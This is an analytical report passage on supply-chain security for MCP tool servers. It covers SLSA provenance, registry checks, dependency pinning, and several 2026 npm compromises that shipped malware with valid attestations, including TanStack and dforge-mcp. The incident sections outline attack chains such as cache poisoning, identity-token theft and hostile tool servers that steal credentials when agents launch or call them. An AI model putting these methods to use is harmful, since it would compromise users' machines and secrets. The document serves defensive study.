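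Trust on first use produces many false alarms if the comparison is too exact. Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity in each certificate across 165 packages with at least two signed releases, and 125 (75.8%) triggered an alert. Most did because the certificate includes the branch or tag, and many projects create a new tag for every release. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%, but a verifier that ignores it can no longer detect a release from an unofficial branch.

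Genuine releases can also fail the check, so a failure is a good reason to investigate but does not prove an attack. In 2023, a maintainer of semver, a widely used npm package, published a security fix for an old version by hand and without provenance. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages under pnpm's policy, 16 failed, 14 of them because of that one fix.

### A real case: GitHub's MCP server in ToolHive

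Stacklok's ToolHive runs MCP servers in containers, which are isolated environments started from packaged files called images. *From unknown to verified*, published by Stacklok in June 2025, gives the record that ToolHive uses to check GitHub's own MCP server. The record lists expectations that ToolHive compares with the attestation attached to the server's image.

| Field | Expected value | What a mismatch would reveal |
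|---|---|---|
| Repository | `github/github-mcp-server` | The image came from a copy of the project or from another project |
| Signing workflow | `docker-publish.yml` | A job other than the project's usual release job signed it |
| Runner | `github-hosted` | The job ran on a machine that GitHub does not operate |
| Certificate issuer | GitHub Actions' identity service | The signer was something other than a GitHub Actions job, perhaps a person |
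| Sigstore service | Sigstore's public service | The signature belongs to a separate Sigstore installation, such as GitHub's own for private repositories |

If everything matches, the user knows that GitHub's official release workflow, running on GitHub's machines, signed a statement about an image with this hash. If an attacker replaced the image in the registry, the replacement would fail the check, even if the attacker had the right password. An image built from a modified copy of the project with an identical workflow would also fail, because the certificate would contain the copy's address.

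A match proves less about which version the user has, because the record has no field for a branch, tag or commit. An old release with a known security flaw matches just as the newest one does. SLSA lists builds from unofficial branches among its threats and recommends checking for them. Checking ToolHive's five fields might miss such a build, depending on when the workflow runs.

A match also does not show that the workflow was under its owner's control. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own authorized workflows. Stacklok's promise to users, "know exactly what you're running", is true of the image's identity but not of its behaviour.

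When Stacklok announced the feature, ToolHive by default warned about a failed check and started the server anyway. Users could make the check compulsory or turn it off. Stacklok's *Registry criteria* includes provenance verification and SLSA level assessment among its criteria for listing a server. However, Stacklok's instructions for adding a server put the provenance fields under "Optional but Recommended", so a listed server may not have a record to check.

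### What SLSA excludes

SLSA does not assess code quality, and a carelessly written program can reach Level 3. It also does not address malicious producers, so users need another basis for trust, such as a large, active user community or a company with a reputation to lose. The specification calls deciding whether to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

SLSA rates a package separately from its dependencies because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had reached it, and work would have to start with the least risky components. Packages that a program loads only when it runs are outside SLSA's model of the program's build, and SLSA treats each as a separate artifact with its own threats. Much of a Python tool server consists of such packages.

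*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature on an MCP release covers a hidden routine just as it covers the surrounding code.

These exclusions are reasonable when the user already trusts the software's producer. For example, someone who installs GitHub's MCP server has presumably decided to trust GitHub and only wants to know that the image came from GitHub. But a user who converts an unknown repository into a tool server has not decided to trust its owner.

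### A generator inside the build

Many generated servers would not reach SLSA Level 1. A server that someone generates with Code2MCP and uses on their own computer is at Level 0, which SLSA intends for software that people build and run on the same machine. A record that identified the server by its hash and described the conversion could bring it to Level 1, but not to Level 2, which requires a hosted platform.

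Suppose instead that somebody runs Code2MCP as a GitHub Actions job to convert SymPy, and that the platform meets Level 3. The external parameters would include SymPy's repository address, and the dependencies would probably include the commit. But the job has to request the most important code from a language model on another company's computers.

SLSA Level 3 permits network access during a build. Its isolation rule requires only that any outside influence on a build be something the build requested. Under the specification, this rule "does not prohibit a build from calling out to a remote execution service" beyond the platform's trust boundary. Hermetic builds, which run without network access, are only an idea for a future level. The specification limits Level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

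The record may also omit the model. The build fetches the model's reply, so the reply plausibly counts as a dependency, and SLSA recommends listing dependencies that could affect the result. But that list is best effort, so a record without the model can still qualify for Level 3. The same applies to the summary that Code2MCP may fetch from DeepWiki.

The lenient reading seems better, although the specification does not discuss language models. A stricter reading is possible because the specification explains that a complete list of external parameters means an outside party has no other way to influence the build, and the company that runs the model certainly influences it. However, so does any website from which a build downloads a library, and the specification clearly treats those downloads as dependencies.

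Recording the model's name would help an investigator, but it would not identify the model as exactly as a hash identifies a file. OpenAI does not publish the files that make up gpt-4o, so nobody outside the company can compute their hash. A Level 2 platform may also let the tenant fill in the list of dependencies, in which case the generator would supply the information.

ToolRosella, which chooses a repository from the user's description of a task, could leave an even larger gap. SLSA would treat the description as the external parameter and the repository as something the build fetched later, so the platform could omit the repository from the provenance and still meet Level 3.

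### How a hostile repository could qualify

If an honest person uses a Level 3 platform to convert an upstream repository containing malicious code into a tool server, the platform can still meet every requirement and sign a true record. A verifier that expects this repository will accept the server, just as it would have accepted flatmap-stream if the attacker had committed the malicious code openly.

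SLSA's advice on expectations assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository, whereas here the attacker owns the repository. The specification would count the owner as a malicious producer if the owner released the server. Here somebody else releases it, and the repository is only a dependency of the build. Neither malicious producers nor the security of dependencies affects the Build Level.

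Level 3 would still limit the damage when Code2MCP's smoke test runs the upstream code, because that code could not reach the signing key or affect another user's conversion.

An imported package could still affect its own conversion. SLSA describes a case in which a project loads a compromised package during its tests and the package alters the software being built. The specification suggests running tests in a separate environment that cannot write to the output. Code2MCP's isolated workers separate one conversion from another, but its workflow description does not mention such a barrier between the imported package and the new server's files.

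### A signed build after an unsigned generation

The generator can run outside the recorded build. Someone could generate a wrapper on a laptop, commit it to a new GitHub repository and let GitHub Actions build the package. The provenance could then reach Level 3 and correctly list the new repository but contain no record of the generator, the model or the original project.

SLSA covers a similar problem, in which a program on the tenant's computer computes build settings before sending them to the platform. It treats that computation as a separate build that needs its own protection, and notes that this is difficult on an untrusted workstation. By the same reasoning, the generation of a wrapper should have its own provenance. But a verifier that sees only a package and a repository cannot tell that an earlier step took place. SLSA reserves the word "source" for material that people wrote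 or reviewed, but the Build Track does not check whether anyone did so.

### Who the producer is and who sets expectations

In SLSA, the producer is whoever owns and releases the software. If the person who ran the conversion publishes the generated SymPy server, they are the producer, even if they neither wrote nor read any of its code. SymPy's maintainers and Code2MCP's developers are not. If that person keeps the server for their own use, they are both the producer and the only consumer, so a promise from producer to consumer gives them no added assurance.

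This also makes it hard to set expectations. Trust on first use offers no protection for a server that nobody has published before, because the first version is the one that needs checking. If the producer set the expectations, they would come from someone with no special knowledge of the code. And if the upstream project has not accepted Code2MCP's pull request, the wrapper may have no official repository that a verifier could tie its name to.

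A company could still set some useful expectations. For example, it might accept only servers that its own installation of a particular generator had built, on a particular platform, from repositories its staff had approved. Checking provenance against that policy would catch a server built from an unapproved repository or modified after the build. Staff would still have to decide which repositories to approve, and no field in the provenance helps with that.

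A generator that takes free text is harder to control. SLSA advises platforms to keep external parameters few and simple, and warns that a list of commands is impractical to verify because it changes with every build. A task description like ToolRosella's is also impractical to verify, since nobody can list in advance all the descriptions that lead to a safe server.

### What MCP catalogues verify about origin

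The official MCP Registry mainly verifies names. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain under which they list a server. MCP Registry's *Package Types* adds that an npm package must contain the server's registered name, which prevents a stranger from listing someone else's package as their own. This check does not show which source code the package came from, and the registry leaves code scanning to others. MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

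A generated server can pass these checks easily because its publisher needs only a GitHub account and a package containing the right name, and has a real account and a real package.

A verified name also does not identify particular software. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found 370 that had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Many servers run on their provider's computers, so users never receive a file whose hash they could check.

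Docker, whose software runs containers, checks more for the servers it builds itself. It automatically rejects any entry that doesn't specify an exact commit (Docker, 2025). It builds the image from that commit, labels the image with the commit's identifier and signs it with Docker's own key, so anyone can confirm which commit Docker says it used. The catalogue also separates known publishers from community contributors. AI agents review upstream changes, and people make the final decision. Docker's catalogue ties a server to its source more firmly than the others do, but if that source is a wrapper somebody generated elsewhere, the server can be traced back only to the finished wrapper.

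Some catalogue owners repackage other people's servers. Obot's *MCP Server Supply Chain Security* describes how the company builds servers from npm and PyPI into its own images, and signs and scans the results. The signature lets users accept only images that Obot has processed. But the signature covers only Obot's packaging step, and the original package may have no provenance.

In *OCI Images as MCP Packaging*, Osorio, who created ToolHive, writes that a container image can have any in-toto attestation attached, while npm supports only build provenance and PyPI only a record of publication. Osorio also lists misleading tool descriptions among the problems that container packaging does not solve today.

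### How common provenance is

Nobody appears to have published a count of MCP servers with SLSA provenance. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* collected 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025, so there are many to check. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a different kind of attestation, which a server would present when an agent's software connects to it. Public servers do not publish these attestations, so for now the proposal relies on a list that the user's side signs.

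The nearest figures are for packages in general. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) examined npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems and found attestations for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Between 14.7% and 42.4% had no valid link to a source repository, so a verifier would have no obvious repository to expect in an attestation.

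Santos-Grueiro found much higher shares on npm, where 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had provenance. That sample included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so it left out most neglected projects. The median MCP project in Toeppe and colleagues' dataset had published only one release, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to MCP servers.

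The analyst firm RedMonk wrote in July 2026 that provenance and trusted publishing, in which a workflow releases a package under its own short-lived identity, were becoming standard features of the major registries. Most packages do not yet use these features.

### Why projects struggle to adopt SLSA

In *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain*, Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024) studied 1,523 GitHub discussions of SLSA from 233 repositories between June 2021 and September 2023. They used a statistical model to sort the discussions by topic and then read 179 of them closely.

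| Difficulty | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 |
| Unclear communication, including definitions and documentation | 357 |
| Limited feasibility, including verification and two-person review | 219 |
| Unclear relevance | 46 |

Producing the provenance caused much of the trouble. One developer got the official tool to run by guesswork but could not work out how to refer to the finished file, whose path remained "a mystery". Others worried that the provenance might contain usernames or login details, or that missing information would make verification fail. Participants' suggestions included simpler tools for producing provenance, better verification and more specific documentation.

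Most of the discussions date from before the stable version of SLSA or from its first months, and the tools have changed since. They come from the SLSA project itself and from projects already using its tools, so Tamanna and colleagues could see where committed users got stuck, but not how many developers had looked at SLSA and decided against it. Someone who generates a server for an afternoon's work has less reason to persist than a maintainer with thousands of users.

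## Malicious releases that carried valid provenance

npm puts a green check mark beside the version number of any package that somebody published with provenance. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the mark leads to the source commit, the workflow file, the build run and the entry in a public log. Many users draw a conclusion from this. The attestation is authentic and lists the project's own repository and release workflow, so the release must be what the maintainer intended. In 2026 attackers repeatedly released malware for which that conclusion was false, even though the attestations were genuine.

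### What the check mark covers

The attestation's authenticity is the best-supported part of this reasoning. According to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*, npm accepts a release with provenance only if it was built on a cloud-hosted machine from a public repository. The package's name, version and hash must match the signed statement, and the repository address in the package's settings must match the one in the signing certificate. npm also compares the statement with the certificate, because its publishing tool writes the statement inside the build, where other code could alter it.

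Users can check the signatures again with `npm audit signatures`. In the example from npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the command examines 1,267 packages and finds verified attestations for 74. The same page warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". The Open Source Security Foundation's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) says that provenance is also not meant to tie a package to a verified person. A green check mark conveys these limits poorly. The 2023 document advises registries to show that a package has provenance without implying that the package is trustworthy.

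A matching repository address is weaker evidence than it seems, because repository names can change hands. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that anyone who claimed certain abandoned GitHub repository names could publish to more than 1,500 npm packages, because the packages' trusted publishing settings still authorized those names. Provenance for such a release would presumably have listed the address a user expected. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that unvalidated authorizations now expire after 48 hours.

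### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. The malware, which researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud, stole passwords and access tokens from computers that installed it, then used them to infect other packages. It reached more than 170 packages in all, and the list in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) includes three whose names suggest that they are MCP servers.

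The attacker did not need a maintainer's password. The SLSA project's account describes three weaknesses that the attacker combined:

1. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. That code could write to a cache of downloaded packages, which the release workflow later reused.
3. Code from the cache could then read the release workflow's short-lived identity token from the machine's memory.

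TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) adds that the altered cache sat unused for almost eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow's tests failed and it skipped its publishing step, but the malware was already running and published the packages itself. A second merge started another release run, which produced the second set of versions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow.

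Kurmi reproduces the provenance of one malicious version. It correctly lists TanStack's repository, its release workflow, the main branch and a GitHub-hosted machine. For GitHub's own MCP server, ToolHive checks the repository, the workflow and the kind of machine. An equivalent check for TanStack would have accepted this malicious version.

The package did not match its source. In Kurmi's example, a clean version had 101 files and a compromised one had 124, including a large script that the project's packaging rules would have excluded. SLSA's argument that it would have stopped the event-stream attack assumes that a trusted build service would expose this kind of mismatch. TanStack used such a service, but the attacker took over the service's identity during a run, and files that the official build had never produced received a valid attestation.

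Trusted publishing made such releases easier in one respect, because the same identity token that authorizes an upload can be used to obtain the signing certificate. Code that obtains the token can therefore both publish and sign. TanStack complained in its postmortem that once a project has set up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases, so any code in the workflow can obtain the right to publish.

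The attacker published the malicious releases within six minutes, but their effects lasted for months. OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that the attacker had taken a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. OpenAI found no evidence that customer data or its published software had been compromised. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that somebody had used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim. Mandiant, the security company it brought in, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana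 delivers to users.

### Were the attestations Level 3?

Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, wrote that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations" and called this the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested malware. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the Level 3 claim. If the claim was right, an attacker had defeated SLSA's highest build level.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the SLSA level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the project listed three Level 3 isolation rules that the attack had violated.

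| What a Level 3 platform must prevent | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| One build putting false entries in a cache that another build uses | A run started by an outsider's pull request filled the cache that the release workflow reused |
| A build reaching the platform's secrets, such as a signing key | The planted code read the identity token from memory |
| One build influencing the environment of a later one | The planted code carried over from the first run to the release run |

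The SLSA project is right about the label. A Build Level describes the platform that ran the build, and a valid signature does not show how well that platform isolates its tenants. The TanStack attestations listed GitHub's ordinary hosted machines as the builder, so a reader had to know from other sources what those machines guarantee. The incident therefore gives no reason to think Level 3 isolation fails, but it is good evidence that even security specialists can misread the level, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

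The claim that Level 3 would have blocked this attack is also convincing, because the attacker needed the shared cache to get from the pull request to the release. But TanStack's users could not raise the level of TanStack's build themselves. A project on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 only by building through a shared workflow that its own developers don't write. The SLSA project acknowledges that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

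The reply concedes that the false attestations were "indistinguishable" from those on legitimate packages. A user who checked for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have found all three. No policy applied to the attestation afterwards could have helped, because "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". The unsafe workflow that let the attacker in falls outside SLSA's scope, and similar mistakes allow other attacks, such as the theft of publishing passwords.

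Packages appeared on npm during both release runs, even though both runs ended in failure. The SLSA project suggests treating this combination as a warning sign, one that does not depend on provenance. An alert for it could have revealed the attack within minutes, but the usual provenance tools do not check whether a run succeeded. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. In its postmortem, TanStack attributes the failed tests to luck. A more careful attacker would not have broken the tests and might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

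### dforge-mcp, 9 September 2026

A later attacker targeted dforge-mcp, an MCP server released on npm, and obtained valid provenance without using a cache or a stolen identity token. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the findings of CloudSEK, a security company that investigated the attack.

On 9 September, an intruder used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. CloudSEK could not establish how the intruder got access but suspects malware on a developer's computer. The account could push changes straight to the main branch. The intruder changed the release workflow so that it would publish without approval, and added the malware. The first malicious version, 0.2.20, would not install. The next, 0.2.21, worked, and new users received it by default for almost 36 minutes.

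GitHub Actions built and published this version in the usual way. Its attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and correctly lists the intruder's commit. The release would also pass npm's audit command. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub, npm or any package, and described each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key".

A higher Build Level would not have helped, because this intruder had no need to interfere with another build or touch the signing key. The repository itself contained the hostile code and the altered build instructions, so even a perfectly isolated platform would have built the same malware and signed an equally accurate record of doing so. By CloudSEK's account, the dforge-mcp package was what the repository's code and build instructions specified, whereas the TanStack attestation was attached to a package that the official build had not produced.

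Evidence about the source might have helped more than evidence about the build. SLSA recommends that users also require Source Track attestations, which record whether a change followed the project's review rules. An intruder with one stolen account would then have needed a second person's approval. This protection works only if the project has a second person to review changes and its users require the attestations.

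The malware was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. When somebody launched the server, that line started a chain of downloads that eventually gave the attacker remote control of the computer. People who had installed version 0.2.21 but never started it were not affected. A defence that only inspects or blocks installation scripts would have missed the malware. Running at launch suits an attack on a tool server, because AI applications commonly launch the local servers they connect to, and may do so at the start of every session.

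CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organization. But when it published its report on 20 September, eleven days after the attack, the maintainer and two of the main vulnerability databases had not issued warnings. Someone who looked up version 0.2.21 then would have found valid provenance and no advisory.

### Other routes to a valid attestation

On 14 July, an attacker compromised four npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project whose tools describe how programs exchange messages. Together, the packages had over 3 million weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably used a publicly disclosed flaw in the project's build pipeline to steal the credentials of the bot account that makes its releases. The attacker then committed malicious code to the repository. According to Microsoft (2026), the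 legitimate release workflows published that code with valid provenance, although it was "built from unauthorized source commits".

The commits were public and the added code was heavily obfuscated, so anyone who followed the link from the attestation to the source would have had good reason to be suspicious, but an installer does not follow that link. The attack partly supports the hope behind SLSA that provenance will force malicious code into the open, but the packages still reached users through ordinary updates. A prerelease came first, and a stable version with the same malicious code followed 24 minutes later.

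The AsyncAPI malware ran when a program imported the package, and turning off installation scripts did not stop it. Code2MCP's smoke test imports the upstream package, so malware of this type in a Python project would run during the conversion, before the user had a server to check.

Attackers compromised the npm package openapi-react-query-codegen, a code generator. It reads a formal description of a web service and writes the code a website needs to call it, using fixed rules rather than a language model. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports that the package had 671,000 monthly downloads and that ten malicious versions were published within 21 minutes on 28 August. Two were test releases without the main malware. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance.

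This attacker did not need a stolen account. The project had a workflow that built and published a trial version of a pull request when someone requested it in a comment. It did not check who made the request, so any GitHub user could run code inside a job that had permission to publish. Level 3 isolation should have kept the signing identity away from that code. But the workflow could still have released a stranger's code as a trial version with accurate provenance, because its purpose was to publish code from pull requests.

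The attacker began publishing a second wave less than a minute after somebody publicly reported the first, and npm users could install the malicious versions until about 23:11 UTC, three hours after the first one appeared. In *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, Endor Labs found that the malware collected cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI. None of these accounts reports that the malware altered the code the generator wrote for its users. Such a change would have been harder to clean up, because removing the package from npm would not have removed code already written into users' projects.

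Large companies are exposed to the same problem. According to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*, an attacker used a compromised GitHub account on 1 June to make Red Hat's existing pipeline republish 32 packages with credential-stealing malware, again with valid attestations. The article argues for npm's staged publishing, which it calls a missing gate between the build pipeline and the version users receive. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud is now public, so any competent attacker can repeat these attacks.

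GitHub runs both the build platform and the registry in all these cases. In July, Ose and Steindler (2026) announced in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* that GitHub had spent several months changing both to disrupt such techniques and limit their impact. The later attacks, in August and September, exploited a project's own unsafe workflow and a maintainer's stolen access, which are hard for a platform to distinguish from legitimate use.

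### What provenance gave investigators

Provenance made these attacks easier to reconstruct, though it did not prevent them. The attestation for dforge-mcp led to the commit from which GitHub had built the malware, where an investigator can see what the intruder changed in the code and release workflow. CloudSEK noticed that the first change to the workflow came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish, and recommends that projects set up an alert for such changes.

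The TanStack attestation contained the number of the workflow run, so Kurmi could look up that run and see that its tests had failed and that it had skipped the publishing step. This showed that something else had uploaded the packages. TanStack's postmortem lists both runs, with start and end times to the second, and when npm received the packages. The event-stream investigators had no comparable record connecting the malicious flatmap-stream package to a build, because the attacker had uploaded it directly.

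Sigstore's log keeps an attestation public after the release is withdrawn, as it did for dforge-mcp 0.2.21. The log does not preserve the source code, so a link to the source is useful only while that source exists. SafeDep reports that the pull requests used against the August code generator have since disappeared from GitHub. OpenSSF advises registries to check periodically that the linked source and build instructions still exist, and to treat a package as having no provenance if they don't.

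The same information would help with generated tool servers. CloudSEK found the malware from the dforge-mcp attack, which it named GHAPPIER, in at least 65 public repositories belonging to 22 accounts. A company that had generated hundreds of servers and recorded the upstream commit for each could check its records against such a list in minutes. Without those records, it would have to search every server's files, and it might not recognize upstream code that a generator had copied into a new project.

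### When the source is hostile from the start

The dforge-mcp attacker had to break into a legitimate project before its provenance could point to malicious source code. The owner of an untrusted repository already controls the source code, so a server generated from that repository can steal its user's passwords even if every field in the server's provenance is correct.

Some publishers create hostile tools from scratch. OSV's *MAL-2026-4205* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes ten npm packages that one account published within 48 hours in May. The packages were MCP servers that posed as security tools for cryptocurrency developers. They stole passwords, wallet keys and other private data during installation and again each time an agent called one of their tools. The publisher did not need to steal an account or exploit a build pipeline.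 If the same code had been in a GitHub repository, a generator could have wrapped it, and accurate provenance would have recorded where it came from.

Users of dforge-mcp had chosen to trust the project, and after the attack they could move to version 0.2.22, as CloudSEK recommends. With an unknown repository, there may never have been a clean version to move to.

The TanStack attack also shows a risk for services that convert repositories for many users. TanStack's mistake was to run a stranger's code in a workflow with too many privileges, but a generator such as Code2MCP has to run strangers' code. If the conversion job also had permission to publish, or shared a cache with other jobs, one hostile repository could put malware into servers generated from harmless repositories, and their provenance would still list the harmless repositories. Level 3 isolation is a good defence against this,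 so the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 matters more for such a service than for a project that builds only its own code.

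## Dependency pinning beneath a tool server

A tool server's provenance describes one package, but much of the code that runs when the server starts comes from other packages. SLSA leaves those dependencies out of the server's Build Level, so users have to control them separately, usually by pinning. Pinning replaces an instruction such as "any recent version" with a fixed reference. Programmers use the word for several kinds of reference, and someone who thinks a server is pinned may have fixed only its outermost layer.

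### Four kinds of pin

| Pin | Example | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | `sympy==1.13.1` | The release that the installer requests | The packages that this release depends on |
| Commit | A Git commit identifier | Every file in the repository | Packages that the project downloads from a registry |
| Content hash | A SHA-256 hash | The exact bytes of one file | That file's dependencies, unless they have hashes too |
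| Lock file | `uv.lock` or `package-lock.json` | The version, and often the hash, of every package in the installation | Anything the program downloads while running, and everything if the installer ignores the lock file |

A commit is a safer reference than a tag such as `v4`, because a repository's owner can move a tag to different code.

Dependencies without a pin are called floating. The project specifies a range of versions, and the installer normally picks the newest one that fits. In npm's notation, `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. By convention, a new first number means the release may be incompatible with earlier ones. The range should therefore let in only compatible updates, but an attacker who controls a package can ignore the convention.

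### New code under an old version number

Suppose somebody publishes the generated SymPy server as version 1.0.0. Its dependency list includes `mcp>=1.12`, which accepts version 1.12 or later of the MCP developer kit for Python. A cautious user configures an agent to run exactly version 1.0.0 of the server.

On Monday, the launcher downloads the server and version 1.12.2 of the kit. On Tuesday, the kit's developers release 1.12.3. On Wednesday, the launcher rebuilds the server's environment and downloads the new kit. The configuration still lists version 1.0.0 of the server, and the server's hash and provenance haven't changed, but new code is running with the user's access.

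A harmless case of this affected lean-lsp-mcp, a tool server for the proof-checking language Lean. Its developer explained in an August 2025 discussion (Lean community chat archive, 2025) that the launcher, uvx, had been updating dependencies automatically. They fixed the server by changing the MCP kit's version requirement from `>=1.12.3` to `==1.12.3`. Users could not have prevented the problem by pinning the server's version, because the version range was in the server's own dependency list.

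Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* advises users to add a version number to each server's configuration, so that upgrades "happen on purpose, after reading the diff". The advice is sensible, but a version number pins only the server's own code.

An attacker can exploit an unpinned dependency after a script has passed review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by SafeDep involving a script for AI agents. When a reviewer looked at the script, its unpinned dependency was harmless or did not exist yet, so there was no malware to find. A malicious version published later would have run without any change to the script. According to the paper, pins and lock files would have prevented this attack with almost no effort.

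### Corelight's measurements

The best evidence on real tool servers comes from James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that he examined an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The workstation's AI assistants started their servers with uvx, which downloads and runs a Python package from one line of configuration. Every configuration entry specified an exact release tag, PyPI version or commit.

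One server, fixed at a single release and with no changes to its configuration, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and the MCP developer kit itself.

One community server's project supplied a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored it and used the package's declared dependencies, so it chose versions of about 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the environment. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a cached environment, but the cache contained 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every couple of days.

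At that rate, a malicious release that stays available for three hours has roughly a 6% chance of reaching a particular machine. That risk is small for one user and one attack, but many machines rebuild their environments, and attackers could target any of a server's dozens of packages. The consequences could also be serious, because in one week the servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

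Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation pulled dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. Pulling them at image build is less risky, since an image stays the same once built. The sample was small and not random. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with the problem, but did not say how many he had spoken to.

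The company then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the list from the first day.

Freezing dependencies works, but they become outdated unless someone updates the lock file. On the day Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have downloaded, including some that were important for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates affected ones the next morning, which is far more work than most people will do for a tool they generated in a few minutes.

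### The npm study

Many projects pin their direct dependencies but not the packages those depend on. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested how much this helps on npm, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects. The study used an npm feature to resolve each project's dependencies as of five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, first with the project's real version ranges and then with every direct dependency pinned. It assumed that nobody updated the pins during the year.

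| Average per project | Real ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies, direct and indirect | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in several versions | 22.38 | 23.51 |

Pinning removed about 1% of the floating dependencies and increased the number of vulnerable ones by about a quarter. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, and a project cannot change the version ranges declared in other people's packages.

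The benefit also shrank as projects grew. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages. That is about 15% fewer floating dependencies with 69 packages, as on Corelight's server, and about 9% fewer with 150. The researchers put the break-even point at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients give slightly less). Above that size, pinning increases the number of floating dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects were that large.

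Pinning can backfire in npm, which lets a project contain several versions of the same package. If a pin conflicts with the version another package needs, npm installs both, and the extra copy may bring more floating dependencies with it. Most other installers, including Python's, allow only one version of each package. For these installers, He and colleagues also expect pinning to do little good and to cause more trouble with version conflicts, but they don't expect it to make the exposure worse.

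The study's title is broader than its finding. The study criticizes pinning only direct dependencies, and recommends that application developers pin all dependencies, direct and indirect, with a lock file, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. But a lock file works only for the program at the top of the dependency tree, so developers who publish a package on npm cannot use its lock file to control which dependency versions their users install.

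Developers treat a tool server as an application with its own lock file, but launchers such as uvx install it as a package.

The researchers also simulated a change to npm that would let packages pass on their lock files. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages used this feature and reviewed every update, the expected spread of a malicious release would fall by 76%, compared with 30% if they pinned only direct dependencies. This assumes that the maintainers recognize every malicious update, which is optimistic.

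Later research has mostly documented the drawbacks of pinning. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) cite several studies of pinned packages falling out of date, including a 2025 comparison by Rahman and colleagues across npm, PyPI and Cargo, Rust's package system.

### What a generator would have to pin

Code2MCP's environment agent keeps exact dependency versions where the upstream repository gives them, so whether a server's dependencies are pinned depends first on whether the upstream owner pinned them. If the repository gives only version ranges, two conversions a month apart can use different package versions. If it has no dependency file, the language model has to infer what the code needs.

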